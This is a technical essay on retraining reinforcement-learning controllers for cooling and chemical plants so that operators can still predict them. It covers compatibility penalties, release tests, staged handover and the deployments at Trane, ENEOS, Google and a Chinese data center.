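In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how people cope when a program they have learned to work with changes. They paid online workers to label 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. The program's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn as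 they went, such as failing on every blue square.

After 75 objects, some workers got a new version that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better when the new version's errors were a subset of the old ones, but when it also made errors in new places, they did worse than teams whose program had never changed, because the workers had to relearn the pattern of errors.

An improved program can still reduce a worker's earnings. A worker who knows the old version's error pattern perfectly earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose all of the new version's errors fall on objects where this worker has learned to trust the advice. Until the worker notices, the advice they accept is right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%, which earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

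The workers were novices receiving advice on a made-up task, so the size of the loss won't carry over to a control room. The mechanism probably will, because an operator's sense of what is normal is also a learned pattern.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining breaks such patterns. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital. Every classifier became more accurate, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a training penalty for new errors raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

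### Training from the last approved version

The simplest remedy is to start retraining from the approved version's weights. This avoids random initial weights, but nothing keeps the policy near its starting point during training. The same was true of the networks that Braniff and Tian started from a linear controller. Networks that train for a long time can also lose some of their ability to learn. Tang and Berseth list resetting the network among the effective remedies, but a reset brings back random weights.

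If the engineer does retrain from scratch, using more computing time can preserve some consistency. The engineer trains ten versions with different seeds, drops those that miss the acceptance criterion, and releases the one that behaves most like the approved version.

A stronger remedy is to make the approved version the reference policy. The engineer has an exact copy of it, so this penalty avoids the errors that come with a clone of the operators. However, the reference moves with every release. Take the second-chiller example with λ = 2, and suppose that the estimated values never change and each new version uses the one before it as its reference:

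| Version | Leave it off | Start early | Start early and raise setpoint | Distance from previous version (nats) | Distance from operators (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 80% | 18% | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 47% | 29% | 24% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 23% | 24% | 53% | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 8% | 13% | 79% | 0.16 | 2.69 |

Each version is within 0.21 nats of the one before, yet version 4 is the same policy that λ = 0.5 would have produced in a single step. If the plant always takes the most probable action, operators see no change in versions 1 and 2 and a complete reversal in version 3.

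To limit the total drift, the engineer can keep the operators' practice as a second, fixed reference. For the condenser-water setpoint, the new version would minimize

(u − 21)² + λ(u − 26)² + μ(u − u_old)²

where u_old is the previous version's setpoint. With λ = 1 and μ = 2, successive versions choose 24.75, 24.1 and 23.8 °C and approach 23.5 °C, which is where λ = 1 alone would have gone at once. The weight μ determines how fast the versions get there, and λ determines where they stop.

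If someone has replaced a weather sensor, the engineer should correct its readings before passing them to the old controller. Otherwise the old controller will respond to the wrong weather, and the penalty for differing from it will pull the new controller toward that response.

### Limiting the change at each training update

Some algorithms apply a penalty of this kind inside a single training run. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (Azar, Gómez and Kappen, 2010) reduces the reward at each round by the KL divergence from a baseline policy, then uses the new policy as the next baseline. The policy provably converges to the optimal one, which is good for performance but means that the starting behavior eventually has no influence.

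*Leverage the Average* (2020) shows that a KL penalty toward the previous policy also implicitly averages the value estimates from all rounds. If the estimate for an early chiller start is 1 unit too high in one round out of ten, that error raises the average by only 0.1. Two training runs with different random errors should therefore produce more similar controllers, although the theory relies on assumptions that neural networks don't fully satisfy.

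A KL penalty doesn't ensure that each update is an improvement. Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, therefore also mix the new policy with the old one:

ζ · π_new + (1 − ζ) · π_old

The algorithm calculates ζ, the new policy's share, from how much better it expects that policy to be, so an update with a small expected improvement gets a small share. A plant could phase in a new version similarly by placing the setpoint a quarter of the way from the old version's choice to the new one's for the first few weeks. This doesn't work for starting a chiller, because mixing the two versions would mean choosing between them at random.

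ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses an algorithm that appears to belong to this family. The automation company Yokogawa developed the algorithm, called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tests a closely related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant, and that algorithm builds directly on dynamic policy programming. In *Deep reinforcement learning with smooth policy update*, Tsurumine, Cui and colleagues (2019), from the Nara Institute, warn that learning can deteriorate drastically when a new policy differs radically from the previous one.

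But such a penalty limits the size of each step within one training run. Many small steps can add up, as they do in the table, so the penalty keeps two releases close only if training for the second starts from the first and is short.

Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, reduces churn by penalizing changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch of states at every update. It also improved learning on several sets of games and simulated robots. However, removing all churn during training could do harm. Schaul and colleagues found that churn makes agents try different actions, and that some agents stopped learning when they had neither churn nor deliberate exploration. Only the difference between the approved controller and the finished new one matters to plant operators.

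### Averaging several models

A controller can also average the outputs of several networks trained from different seeds. If a single network's setpoint has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C across seeds, two single networks typically differ by about 0.85 °C, while two controllers that each average five networks differ by about 0.38 °C.

For on/off decisions, the networks vote, which helps less when the decision is close. Suppose 90% of networks would start the second chiller in a given situation. Two single networks would disagree 18% of the time, while the majority votes of two groups of five would disagree less than 2% of the time. If only 60% of networks would start it, those figures are 48% and 43%, so voting leaves near-ties almost as unstable as before. A direct rule works better for near-ties, for example keeping the approved version's choice unless the new version estimates that another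 action saves at least 1% more.

### The release test

The release test compares the old and new versions' outputs on a fixed set of plant states from the historian. If a change affects one state in 1,000, a random set of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such state. The states should come from several seasons, because 3,000 consecutive readings cover only ten days of similar weather.

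Suppose that two candidates meet the acceptance criterion and save the same amount of electricity. Their condenser-water setpoints differ from the old version's as follows:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.13 °C | 0.30 °C |
| Largest difference | 5 °C | 0.4 °C |
| States that differ by more than 1 °C | 60 | 0 |

Candidate A has the smaller average difference from the old controller, but it differs by 3 to 5 °C in 60 of the 3,000 states and by only about 0.05 °C in the rest. Those 60 states all come from cool evenings with the load just under one chiller's capacity. They make up 2% of the set, which corresponds to about 60 evenings a year if each lasts three hours. On those evenings, operators would be supervising a controller whose behavior they don't know, whereas few of them would notice the change to candidate B.

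The engineer should sort the differences between the old and new controllers' actions by size, group the largest by the conditions they share, and estimate in the simulator what each group saves. A large change that saves nothing is probably an accident of training, and the engineer can retrain with a heavier penalty for departing from the old controller in those states. ENEOS had a similar rule before its first deployment. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, the team returned to training if the model's behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

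If the change does save money, the operators should see it before it reaches the plant. The threshold can be the 1 °C tolerance from the acceptance criterion, so that a difference above 1 °C goes live only after every shift has seen an example with both versions plotted on the same trend chart.

The engineer can test the new version with the forecasts that operators made when the plant approved the old one. The engineer restarts the simulator from the same situations, lets the new version run for an hour, and checks the old forecasts against what it does. Suppose operators were wrong about the old version in 6 of 156 cases, or one in 26. For the new version, nine of the 150 correct forecasts are now wrong and two of the six misses are now right, which leaves 13 misses, or one in 12. The criterion allows one in 24, so the operators need practice with the new version before they supervise it.

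A retrained controller could match the old one on every recorded day and still act differently in other conditions, such as when a sensor fails, so the test set needs simulated upsets as well. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visited the same states and took the same actions while relying on different inputs. Groups of these policies coped better with changed conditions than single ones did. The new version can also run beside the old one for two weeks without controlling anything, while the plant logs where the two disagree.

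After a retrained controller is released, the plant needs to be able to return to the old version. The engineer should store the old version's weights together with its input scaling and limits, and apply the 1 °C move limit when switching back, since that switch can cause a jump too. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, ENEOS staff building a new model said that if it failed, "we can go right back to our current model". Switching back works only while the old version still suits the plant's sensors and equipment.

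The historian should also record which version was running. According to the same customer story, a new version of the ENEOS model started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown. Both statements may be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but an engineer comparing operators' reactions before and after an update would need to know whether the model had changed.

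### How often to retrain

A controller that never changes becomes less suitable as the plant does. Suppose the invented plant's cooling towers foul, so that the cheapest condenser-water temperature rises by 0.2 °C a month, and that no sensor reveals this to the controller. With each squared degree worth 24,000 a year, the lost savings depend on the interval between retrainings:

| Interval | Error just before retraining | Savings lost per year |
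|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.4 °C | 46,000 |
| 6 months | 1.2 °C | 11,500 |
| 3 months | 0.6 °C | 2,900 |
| 1 month | 0.2 °C | 300 |

Halving the interval cuts the loss to a quarter, so most of the benefit comes from the first few retrainings a year. Going from quarterly to monthly retraining saves only 2,600, which is probably less than eight more rounds of release testing would cost. Monthly updates may also leave operators permanently behind if they need six weeks to learn a new version. Luo and colleagues' system retrained every day, which leaves no time to test each version with operators.

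A plant can also retrain its controller when something changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) write in *Smart control, real impact* that FKDPP is meant to run without retraining for every operational change. Most of them work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC. For the invented plant, a new chiller or a cleaned tower would justify an extra release, but an ordinary hot week would not.

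The penalty toward the old version does the most harm right after such a change. If the new chiller accepts colder condenser water, the old version's choices are out of date in the conditions where the plant could save more, and the engineer should lower μ there. The plant can also no longer reach some of the 3,000 test states. Replacing a tenth of the set each year keeps it realistic while leaving enough old states to compare one release with the next.

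## What deployed controllers in cooling and chemical plants show

Few learned controllers have run a real plant for long enough to need retraining. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, sorted 28 studies of control methods by where the researchers had tested them. Eighteen had used only simulation, and five had reached physical hardware or a working facility. (The counts are rough, because the sorting relied on abstracts.)

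Four deployments show what happens on real equipment:

| Deployment | What the controller sets | What did the job before |
|---|---|---|
| Trane's two customer sites | 12 setpoints and on/off commands for a chiller plant | Written rules |
| ENEOS Materials' distillation column | Two valves | Operators, about every 15 minutes |
| Google's data centers | Cooling-plant settings | Written rules, plus operators carrying out a program's recommendations |
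| Two server rooms in a Chinese data center | Fan speed and valve opening on up to 11 cooling units | A PID loop on each unit |

Luo and colleagues ran the Trane trials at a university and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The ENEOS column in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A team mostly from Tsinghua University described the Chinese deployment in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

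The ENEOS evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. The 2026 account in Control Global, sponsored by Yokogawa, covers a talk that ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura gave at Yokogawa's conference. The other accounts are Yokogawa's customer story and press release.

Sakura said ENEOS left PID loops alone where they worked well and looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work. Operators who adjusted two valves 96 times a day knew how the column responded to each valve, so they were well placed to judge the controller's moves and quick to notice any they wouldn't have made.

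### Whether Google's system used reinforcement learning

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system without using the term reinforcement learning. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and picks the best combination that meets the safety constraints. This description would also fit predictive control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but doesn't count Google's data centers unless a public first-hand source confirms that they used it.

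Some indirect evidence supports grouping the Trane controller with the one that cools Google's data centers. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their Trane algorithm reinforcement learning and say it is "similar" to Google's, but the two could still differ in important ways.

Predictive control estimates the result of a planned sequence of moves, while reinforcement learning estimates the result of one move followed by the controller's own later behavior. The Trane system looked only 15 minutes ahead, or three control steps, so the two estimates would probably have been close. The label also makes little difference to operators, because under either method a program searches a huge number of options every five minutes, which no one can do in their head.

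### Handing over control in stages

ENEOS trained its controller on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers then checked its behavior. For the next six months, operators reviewed the settings it recommended and typed those they accepted into the control system. The controller then ran the valves itself for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

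Google also began with recommendations. From 2016, a program suggested actions, which operators vetted and carried out. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators learned new practices from the program, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that following its advice took too much effort. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, which led to direct control in 2017.

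The Chinese data center handed over its cooling units in stages. The researchers first inspected the learned controller's outputs without letting it act. The data center then let it run 4 of a room's 10 or 11 cooling units, and later 6, while PID loops ran the rest. Finally, the controller ran all of them. Running both kinds of control in the same room let staff compare them. In one test, the load on a server rack dropped sharply and then rose again. A unit under PID control kept its fan speed unchanged, while the learned controller adjusted a unit nearby.

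In the Trane trials, the learned controller and the written rules ran the plant on alternating days. The learned controller took over only after an operator of the building's control system flipped a switch. Alternating days helps in measuring savings, because both run under similar weather and loads, but it makes the learned controller harder for operators to get used to. They saw it only every other day, and because the team retrained it daily, they never saw the same version on two different days.

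Luo and colleagues did have a test for new models, but it involved engineers, not operators. They collected a few dozen relationships that experts expected and historical data confirmed. For example, running two chillers uses more electricity than running one when the load is low, but less when it is high. They then changed one action at a time in the model's inputs and measured how far its predictions departed from the expected change. They gave the average departure the most weight when deciding whether to deploy a model, and sometimes accepted a larger overall prediction error to reduce it.

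Early models failed this test badly. The written rules had kept many settings constant, so the models learned to ignore the actions and predict energy use from the weather and load alone.

In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) suggest a stage before any of these, in which a learned controller runs in shadow on a real system. Its decisions are logged and compared with the existing controller's before it is phased in. Their own work is a simulated benchmark based on the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

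Shadow operation can catch gross errors safely, but it may hide the behavior operators need to see. Suppose the invented plant runs the ramp controller in shadow while the old rules hold the condenser-water setpoint at 26 °C. At two o'clock the controller proposes 25 °C. Five minutes later the setpoint is still 26 °C, so it proposes 25 °C again. After six hours, the log contains 72 proposals of 25 °C and no sign that the controller would have lowered the setpoint to 21 °C if it had been in control. The engineer could feed the controller its last proposal instead of the real setpoint, but the water temperature would still come from a plant running at 26 °C.

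Typing in the recommendations by hand, as the ENEOS operators did, avoids this problem because the plant's state actually changes and the next recommendation starts from the new state. It also takes far more work.

### What limited the moves

The Trane controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on predicted sensor readings. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation violated a constraint, but they had never needed to list every constraint in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through nested minimums and maximums. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, and control went back to the written rules. The engineers also compared the controller's decisions with those of the written rules and found that the written rules sometimes led to actions that the constraints forbade the controller to take, so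 they relaxed those constraints.

A list like this protects the equipment, but it doesn't make the controller much more predictable to operators, because no operator can keep 83 constraints in mind. Some simpler restrictions probably helped operators more. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, and no chiller could switch on or off more than once every two hours. The team added these restrictions because the long-lasting effects of starting a chiller are hard to learn, but they also left one of the most visible decisions to rules that people could read.

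The controller's other moves had a maximum size. At each step, it chose among candidate settings that were mostly close to the current ones, with a few further away. A hard limit like this doesn't stop a controller from zigzagging or from taking the largest permitted step every time.

Luo and colleagues also chose an objective that facility managers could understand. The Trane controller minimized average power use over the next 15 minutes, which a manager can check against a meter. The Chinese controller discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, which spreads the weight over roughly 100 steps, or eight hours, with no clear cutoff. The shorter horizon also keeps the Trane controller from making a puzzling move now for a benefit four hours later, though it gives up any savings that depend on such moves.

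Google's system had eight safety mechanisms. It dropped actions whose results it couldn't predict with confidence, and it checked the chosen actions against limits the operators had set. The local control system then checked them again. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the software smoothed the transfer back to the written rules to prevent sudden changes, which addresses part of the takeover problem.

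Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used and accepted smaller savings. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A wider range should go through the same release test as a retrained controller, because either change can lead to moves that operators have never seen.

At ENEOS, the controller worked within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The controller kept the column's liquid level within 5% of the target, and staff hoped to narrow the margin to 2%.

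The Chinese controller's training objective included a reference penalty, which was the squared departure from the actions in 15 to 20 months of logged data. An output filter then averaged each command with the four before it. If the policy's command for a fan drops from 60% to 40% speed, the fan gets 56%, 52%, 48%, 44% and then 40%, over 20 minutes.

The result still didn't look like PID control. Under PID, some fans had run at nearly constant speed for long periods, while the learned controller kept adjusting them, generally running the fans slower and opening the water valves slightly wider. But the PID period also included a short burst of drastic changes, and the learned controller made none. By the definitions used here, the learned controller was less familiar than the PID loops but made smaller sudden moves. Evidently, penalizing the distance from each logged action doesn't guarantee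 that a whole day's trend will look familiar.

### What surprised operators

Colder condenser water, the main surprise in the invented plant, also occurred in practice. At a Trane site, the written rules held the condenser-water setpoint constant, while the learned controller chose lower setpoints on average. In Google's data centers, the system used winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which the operator Dan Fuenffinger called "amazing". An engineer could predict this behavior from the physics alone and tell operators about it before the controller starts.

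Other surprises are harder to foresee. One of the Trane plants had a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) on the temperature of chilled water leaving the plant. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor that the limit applied to, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F. The learned controller worked this out from the data and set the chiller to 47 °F. This was correct and saved energy, but an operator who saw 47 °F on the screen would reasonably have thought the controller was breaking the limit. After someone recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same setting does break the limit until the controller learns the new readings.

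The Trane controller explored deliberately on 5% of its steps, or about 14 times a day. If these experiments occurred independently, 46% of hours contained at least one. Operators therefore couldn't have forecast every move even if they had understood the controller perfectly.

The team had a good reason for this. The written rules had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller, but they had varied too little to show what each action did, so the team trained the final models only on data from the learned controller's operation. A plant that wants both varied data and predictable behavior could run the experiments on announced days or within a range that operators know.

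In Yokogawa's customer story about ENEOS, a staff member recalls that several operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it could do things with the valves "that they had not thought of". By then, operators had spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations.

Entering the controller's settings by hand may have hidden part of its behavior. Staff said that a person can't operate both valves at once but the controller can, so the combined moves may have appeared only when it acted alone. Operators also entered only the settings they accepted, so they may never have seen what the rejected ones would have done. A few days of supervised direct control at the end of the review period might have revealed this behavior earlier.

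The nervousness faded, and staff said they could learn new techniques by watching the controller. Operators' practice may therefore move toward the controller's over time, as it did when Google's operators learned from the program's recommendations. An engineer who refits the reference policy years later would then be copying habits that partly came from the controller.

### What the plants saved

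| Deployment | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Trane sites | 9% and 13% of the chiller plant's energy | Written rules, on alternating days |
| ENEOS column | About 40% of the steam used to hold the liquid level | Manual control |
| Google's data centers | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later | The same data centers' past performance |
| Chinese server rooms | 14% to 21% of the cooling units' energy, relative to server energy | PID control, in periods with similar load |

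The Trane result is the most convincing because each test ran for about three months and the analysis compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. The team had also tuned the written rules beforehand, so a typical plant might save more. But the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved less when the weather was hot and the load high, because the equipment was already near full capacity. A plant with long, hot summers might save less.

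Google compared performance under the controller with its own past performance, so the comparison can't separate the controller's effect from other improvements made at the same time. Its earlier claim that its recommendation system cut cooling energy by 40% has drawn criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

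In the Chinese data center, the researchers picked periods with similar server loads for their main comparison. In a separate test on four cooling units, they ran the learned controller for two weeks and then PID control for two, so the weather and server load may have differed. When the learned controller ran all the units, the savings in cooling-unit electricity reached 21% in one room and 20% in the other. This came to only about 5 kW and 7 kW, or around 1% of each room's total, because the cooling units use little electricity compared with the servers. The chilled-water pumps and water temperature upstream stayed about the same, so the controller apparently wasn't just shifting the work to other equipment.

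The ENEOS figure is the largest but comes from the least rigorous comparison. According to a 2023 Yokogawa press release, the 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to all the steam the plant uses. The baseline was also manual control, with people adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, which leaves more room for improvement than a tuned automatic controller does.

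These percentages can't rank the methods or show how much saving the plants gave up for predictability. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which the reported savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%. No plant published the savings of the same controller with and without its restrictions, so there are no trade-off curves for real plants like those from simulations and games.

Successful projects are more likely to produce a paper or a press release. The trial in the Darmstadt research factory is a useful exception, because the learned controller there missed its target temperature by more than the old rules did.

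### What the plants measured and what they left out

All four accounts report savings, and most also cover constraint violations and running time. The Trane controller met its constraints on sensor readings about as often as the written rules did. The Chinese controller ran for over 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit. ENEOS reported that its controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and a seasonal temperature swing of about 40 °C, with no problems caused by the model.

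A clean record over a short period is weaker evidence than it looks. If violations happen independently, 2,000 hours without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one every four weeks. By the same calculation, the 35-day ENEOS run without a takeover is compatible with a takeover about every 12 days. The four years of routine use are much stronger evidence that the ENEOS column can run this way, but they are not evidence that operators can predict its behavior.

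None of the accounts reports whether operators could forecast the controller's moves, as in the pause-and-predict test. They also omit how many recommendations the ENEOS operators accepted in six months and how their reasons for refusing changed. At the pace of the old manual adjustments, operators would have accepted or rejected about 17,000 recommendations in that time. The acceptance rate would be a poor substitute for operators' forecasts, but the rejected settings would show which moves surprised them.

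Takeovers are almost as poorly documented. ENEOS counted none in its 35-day run, but the phone calls show that some operators wanted to take over and asked first. A count of takeovers depends on whether operators feel free to act. Counting requests to stop along with actual stops gives a better measure of how often the controller worried someone.

In the Trane trials, AI control could end because the controller broke a constraint by too much, found no permitted action, or made someone at the building or on the project team uncomfortable. Luo and colleagues mention investigating such cases, but they don't report how many there were or how many were due to discomfort. Those causes would be easy to separate, since someone had to switch AI control back on by hand each time and could have recorded the reason.

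During the trials, the team switched controllers every day for three months, so control passed from the learned controller to the written rules about 45 times at each site. The team excluded the two hours after every switch from the analysis so that one controller's effects wouldn't count toward the other's savings. The excluded data include what an engineer would want to know about takeovers, such as how far each setpoint jumps and how long the plant takes to settle.

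Another plant could repeat the alternating-day test, keep those hours, and ask operators to forecast the controller's actions every hour on both kinds of day. The forecasts on rule days would show how often operators are wrong about a controller whose rules they can read. If they get one forecast in 20 wrong on those days, it makes little sense to reject a learned controller because they get one in 20 wrong on its days.
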